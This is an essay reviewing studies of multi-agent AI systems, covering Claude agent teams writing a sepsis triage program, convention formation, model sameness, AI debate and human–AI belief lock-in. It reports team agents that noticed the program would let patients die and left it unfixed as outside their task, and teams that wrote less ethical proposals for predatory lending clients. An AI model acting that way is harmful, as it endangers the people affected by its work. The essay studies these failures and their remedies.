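In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single AI agents with teams of nine agents that all ran on the same model. They used five of Anthropic's Claude models and ran most arrangements about 30 times. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. No program could do both, so the agents had to decide how many lives to risk to save money. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients would cost at least $1,445 per patient.

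In each team, a manager divided the work into eight parts and gave each part to a different coder. The teams' programs caught a smaller share of cases than the single agents' programs did. The gap was 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less with two weaker models. But more capable models didn't always have larger gaps. When the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

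To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had another Claude model read the transcripts. Agents in teams less often tested the finished program on real data and less often noticed that it would let patients die. When they noticed, they were less likely to try to fix the problem, and often treated it as outside their part of the work. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility when people do it. Once the researchers allowed for differences in testing, noticing and fixing, the average gap on the sepsis task shrank from 24 points to 4. These differences explained much less of the gap on the news task.

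Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers' instructions stressed safety. Teams did best when one coder was responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change anyone's work, and the manager wrote down the safety requirements at the start. In most cases, teams with both did about as well as single agents. The researchers also had agents write consulting proposals, some for clients who wanted help with predatory lending or evading sanctions. Another Claude model rated the proposals from teams running on Opus 4.1 as less ethical than a single agent's. Adding an independent ethics lead raised the teams' scores above the single agent's.

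The models could see the danger when they worked alone, so the teams failed because of how they divided the work. A safety lead, which is a small institution for criticism, made a large difference. The lead could restore the judgement that a single agent would have shown, but it ran on the same model as the other agents and might not notice a moral error that every copy of the model shared. The study covered only Claude models, which are trained to keep to their instructions, and other models may behave differently in teams.

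### Conventions and committed minorities

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) studied how groups of agents settle on a custom. They paired agents at random from a group of 24. Each agent in a pair chose a letter from a list of ten, and both scored points if their choices matched. The agents remembered only their last five rounds and did not know they belonged to a group. With three of the four models tested, the whole group agreed on one letter within about 15 rounds. Groups then kept their letter indefinitely. Some groups favoured particular letters even though single agents had shown no preference for them, so testing agents one at a time would not have revealed the bias.

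The researchers then added agents that always chose a different letter. The share of such agents needed to convert the group ranged from 2 per cent (1 out of 48) to 67 per cent (16 out of 24, a majority), depending on the model and on which letter the group had adopted. In a similar experiment with people, the threshold was about 25 per cent.

A letter is neither true nor false, so these groups had no error to correct. The dissenters had no argument to offer, so they won by repetition. The experiment therefore shows how conformity works when reasons play no part. A bad custom could spread through such a group as easily as a good one, and a reformer's chances would depend on details of the model rather than on the merits of the reform.

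### How different the models are

A group of different models should contain more potential critics than a group of copies, provided the models really differ. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) tested more than 70 models on open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected 50 answers per model to each of 100 requests and used software to score how close two answers were in meaning, with 1 for identical answers. In 79 per cent of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

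Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these scores had no proper standard of comparison. Two answers to the same request share a subject and a form, so they will look alike even if their ideas differ. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers that expressed different ideas, 20 to 32 per cent of pairs still scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the sameness was real. But neither team collected answers from people, who may also repeat themselves.

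Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time. About 80 per cent of the 750 answers compared time to a river, but the answers also contained 36 other comparisons, some of them alongside the river. Changing the wording of the request made answers more varied. Even so, the river would win any vote among these answers, however good the rarer comparisons were. The study suggests that 15 models may amount to far fewer than 15 independent critics, though it doesn't show that models are as alike in their moral views as in their metaphors.

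### When debate helps

The best evidence that debate corrects errors comes from experiments in which AIs argue and people judge. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 68 people, half of whom held mainstream views about COVID-19 and half of whom were sceptical of those views. The participants judged whether a claim about the disease was true, questioned two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o that argued opposite sides, and then judged again. Their accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent, and both groups gained about 7 points.

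With a single adviser, who argued for the wrong side about half the time, accuracy went from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent. When people started with the right answer and the adviser argued against it, only about half kept it. Horton's theory would predict this difference from people who heard both sides, because they had a rival account to compare with the first.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report five experiments with a total of 507 people. They chose ten little-known technical subjects and arranged for about half the judges to start with a false general belief. People's accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. On related questions that the debate had not covered, it rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

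AI judges started out more accurate but improved less consistently. In one version of the test, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to about 79 per cent, though that fall may have been due to chance. Neither voting nor discussion significantly improved the accuracy of panels of AI judges. In panels of identical models, judges in the minority often gave up right answers, and did so more often than they gave up wrong ones. In panels of different models, they gave up wrong answers more often than right ones. This is some of the most direct evidence that a dissenter who is right is more likely to hold out in a varied group.

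Human judges have weaknesses too. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) describes a study, planned for 400 people, of whether judges favour one side regardless of its merits because of jargon, length, unnoticed fallacies or anchoring (giving too much weight to what they hear first).

Much of the benefit of debate among AIs comes from having several answers to choose from. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) gave seven sets of test questions to groups of five copies of a small model. One copy of Qwen2.5-7B averaged 72 per cent, a majority vote of five copies scored 77, and the best form of debate scored 74. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 62, 72 and 70. On arithmetic, the Qwen copies were right 99 per cent of the time when they voted, but 67 per cent after five rounds of seeing one another's answers.

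Choi and colleagues explain this with a model much like Pólya's urn. Suppose that an agent's belief is an urn with three balls for the right answer and one for the wrong answer, so it answers correctly 75 per cent of the time. It hears an answer from another agent with the same belief and adds a ball of that kind. With probability 0.75, its chance of answering correctly rises to 80 per cent, and with probability 0.25 it falls to 60 per cent. On average, it is

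0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 60 = 75 per cent,

which is where it started. More rounds change individual agents' beliefs but leave the expected accuracy the same.

The agents in this model count answers and ignore the reasons for them. If good arguments persuaded agents more often than bad ones, accuracy would rise with each round. Choi and colleagues got better results when they gave correct answers more influence, but that requires a way to recognize which answers are correct. The task closest to moral judgement was to predict which of two replies people had preferred for being helpful or harmless. Some forms of debate beat voting on this task, but none scored above 54 per cent, which is little better than guessing.

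Using different models may help more. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) reviews earlier work and finds that this is the most consistently reported reason for debate's success. But in one comparison in *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), a mixed group of small models scored 61.9, while the best group of identical models scored 62.6 and the worst 29.3. Mixing therefore brought no gain over the best model, but it avoided most of the loss from picking the worst. That could be valuable in ethics, where nobody can be sure beforehand which model has the best judgement.

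Debate can also narrow the range of ideas, much as full contact did among Derex and Boyd's players, but the rules of the debate can prevent this. In *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), debate among different models scored 85.6 for quality on one set of creative tasks, compared with 79.2 for voting, but produced slightly less varied ideas. When each agent had to approach the problem from a different angle, the ideas were much more varied than with voting, and the quality score was still 84.3.

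### When people and AIs learn from each other

People may also rely on AIs that have learned their opinions from people. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could lock in false beliefs. In its mathematical model, *m* people and one AI estimate an unknown quantity. Each person makes a new, imperfect measurement every round. The AI combines everyone's beliefs and announces the result. People then combine the announcement with their own measurements, treating it as independent evidence even though it partly consists of their own earlier opinions.

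Let λ₁ be the weight that the AI gives to each person's stated confidence, and λ₂ the weight that people give to the AI's. Confidence that passes from the people to the AI and back returns multiplied by

*m*λ₁λ₂.

If the number of people multiplied by the two weights is more than 1, the recycled confidence grows exponentially. Confidence based on new measurements grows only steadily, so early mistakes overwhelm later evidence. With 100 people, this happens if both weights are above 0.1. Qiu and colleagues ran the model 15 times with the product set at 1.1, and the group became certain of a false value every time. At 0.9, the groups approached the truth. A community could avoid false certainty by tracking where its beliefs came from, or by trusting the AI less as more people used it.

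They also used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano to simulate 100 people. The simulated people held opinions taken from an online forum, on questions such as whether population decline is good for future generations, and repeatedly consulted an "authority" that only summarized what they already thought. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale. The simulated people never received new evidence, so the test shows how agreement can reinforce itself but doesn't show whether evidence could have disrupted it.

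Qiu and colleagues looked for real-world evidence in about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 users had with ChatGPT over a year. They sorted the concepts in users' messages into a tree of related ideas and measured diversity by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts were. For moral, political and religious concepts, diversity fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards at each of three dates when the service switched to a newer version of a model. Among the heaviest users, all six measures indicated a loss of diversity after these updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

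This is suggestive, but the mix of users or tasks may have changed at the same time, and what people type into a chatbot does not always reflect what they believe. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and propose randomized experiments.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, worry that a personal assistant could hold people back by reflecting what they used to value. Their model, developed at Google DeepMind, assumes that some set of values best fits current conditions. People adapt towards those values at a rate *w*, while the assistant pulls them back with strength α towards its picture of their past values. The assistant updates that picture at a rate λ. If conditions change at a steady speed *v*, people's values end up behind by

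*v*(α + λ) / (λ*w*).

With the default settings, α and λ are equal, and people lag twice as far behind as they would without the assistant's pull. They may not notice, because the assistant still agrees with them. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

The problem gets worse if laws and institutions also follow what people value. Suppose that outside forces alone would change conditions at speed *v*, but institutions pull conditions towards people's average values at a rate κ. The whole society then changes at speed

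*v* / [1 + (κ/*w*)(1 + α/λ)].

If κ equals *w*, society moves at half of full speed without the assistants' pull, a third when α equals λ, and a seventh when α is five times λ. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation" because people hold back their institutions as well as themselves.

These results follow from the model's assumptions, not from observations of real users. The assistants in it can only pull people towards their past values, not introduce them to new arguments. The proposed remedy is an assistant that loosens its pull when a person's values no longer fit current conditions. Such an assistant would need to know which values fit, and values that fit can still be wrong. An abolitionist in a slave society might count as badly adapted. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting society can be a moral necessity, but their measure of success doesn't reward it.

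### From short runs to centuries

The Claude teams show that capable agents don't always check one another's work. It is much harder to test whether AIs would leave an error uncorrected for centuries. If a group has a 1 per cent chance of correcting an error in each run, there is a 74 per cent chance that it never does so in 30 runs, and a researcher might conclude that it can't. Over a thousand runs, it would almost certainly succeed at least once. The repaired version of the universal-explainer argument depends on whether the chance of correction stays above some fixed minimum, which none of these experiments measured.

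Lasting groups of AIs could do better or worse than these short-lived ones. Srinivasan's teams started fresh each time, so they could not learn from a disaster and appoint their own safety lead. AIs that could revise their aims might also be more willing to question a task than assistants trained to carry it out. But a group with a long history could become more attached to its customs, and new AIs trained on its output could inherit its errors.

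A better experiment would give groups of AIs a shared moral error and let each generation help train the next. Researchers could vary whether the groups listen to dissenters and see whether the chance of correction falls with each generation. Scoring the results would be difficult. Experimenters can look up whether a claim about COVID-19 is true, but they would have to judge whether a group's morals had improved by their own morals, which may contain the same error.
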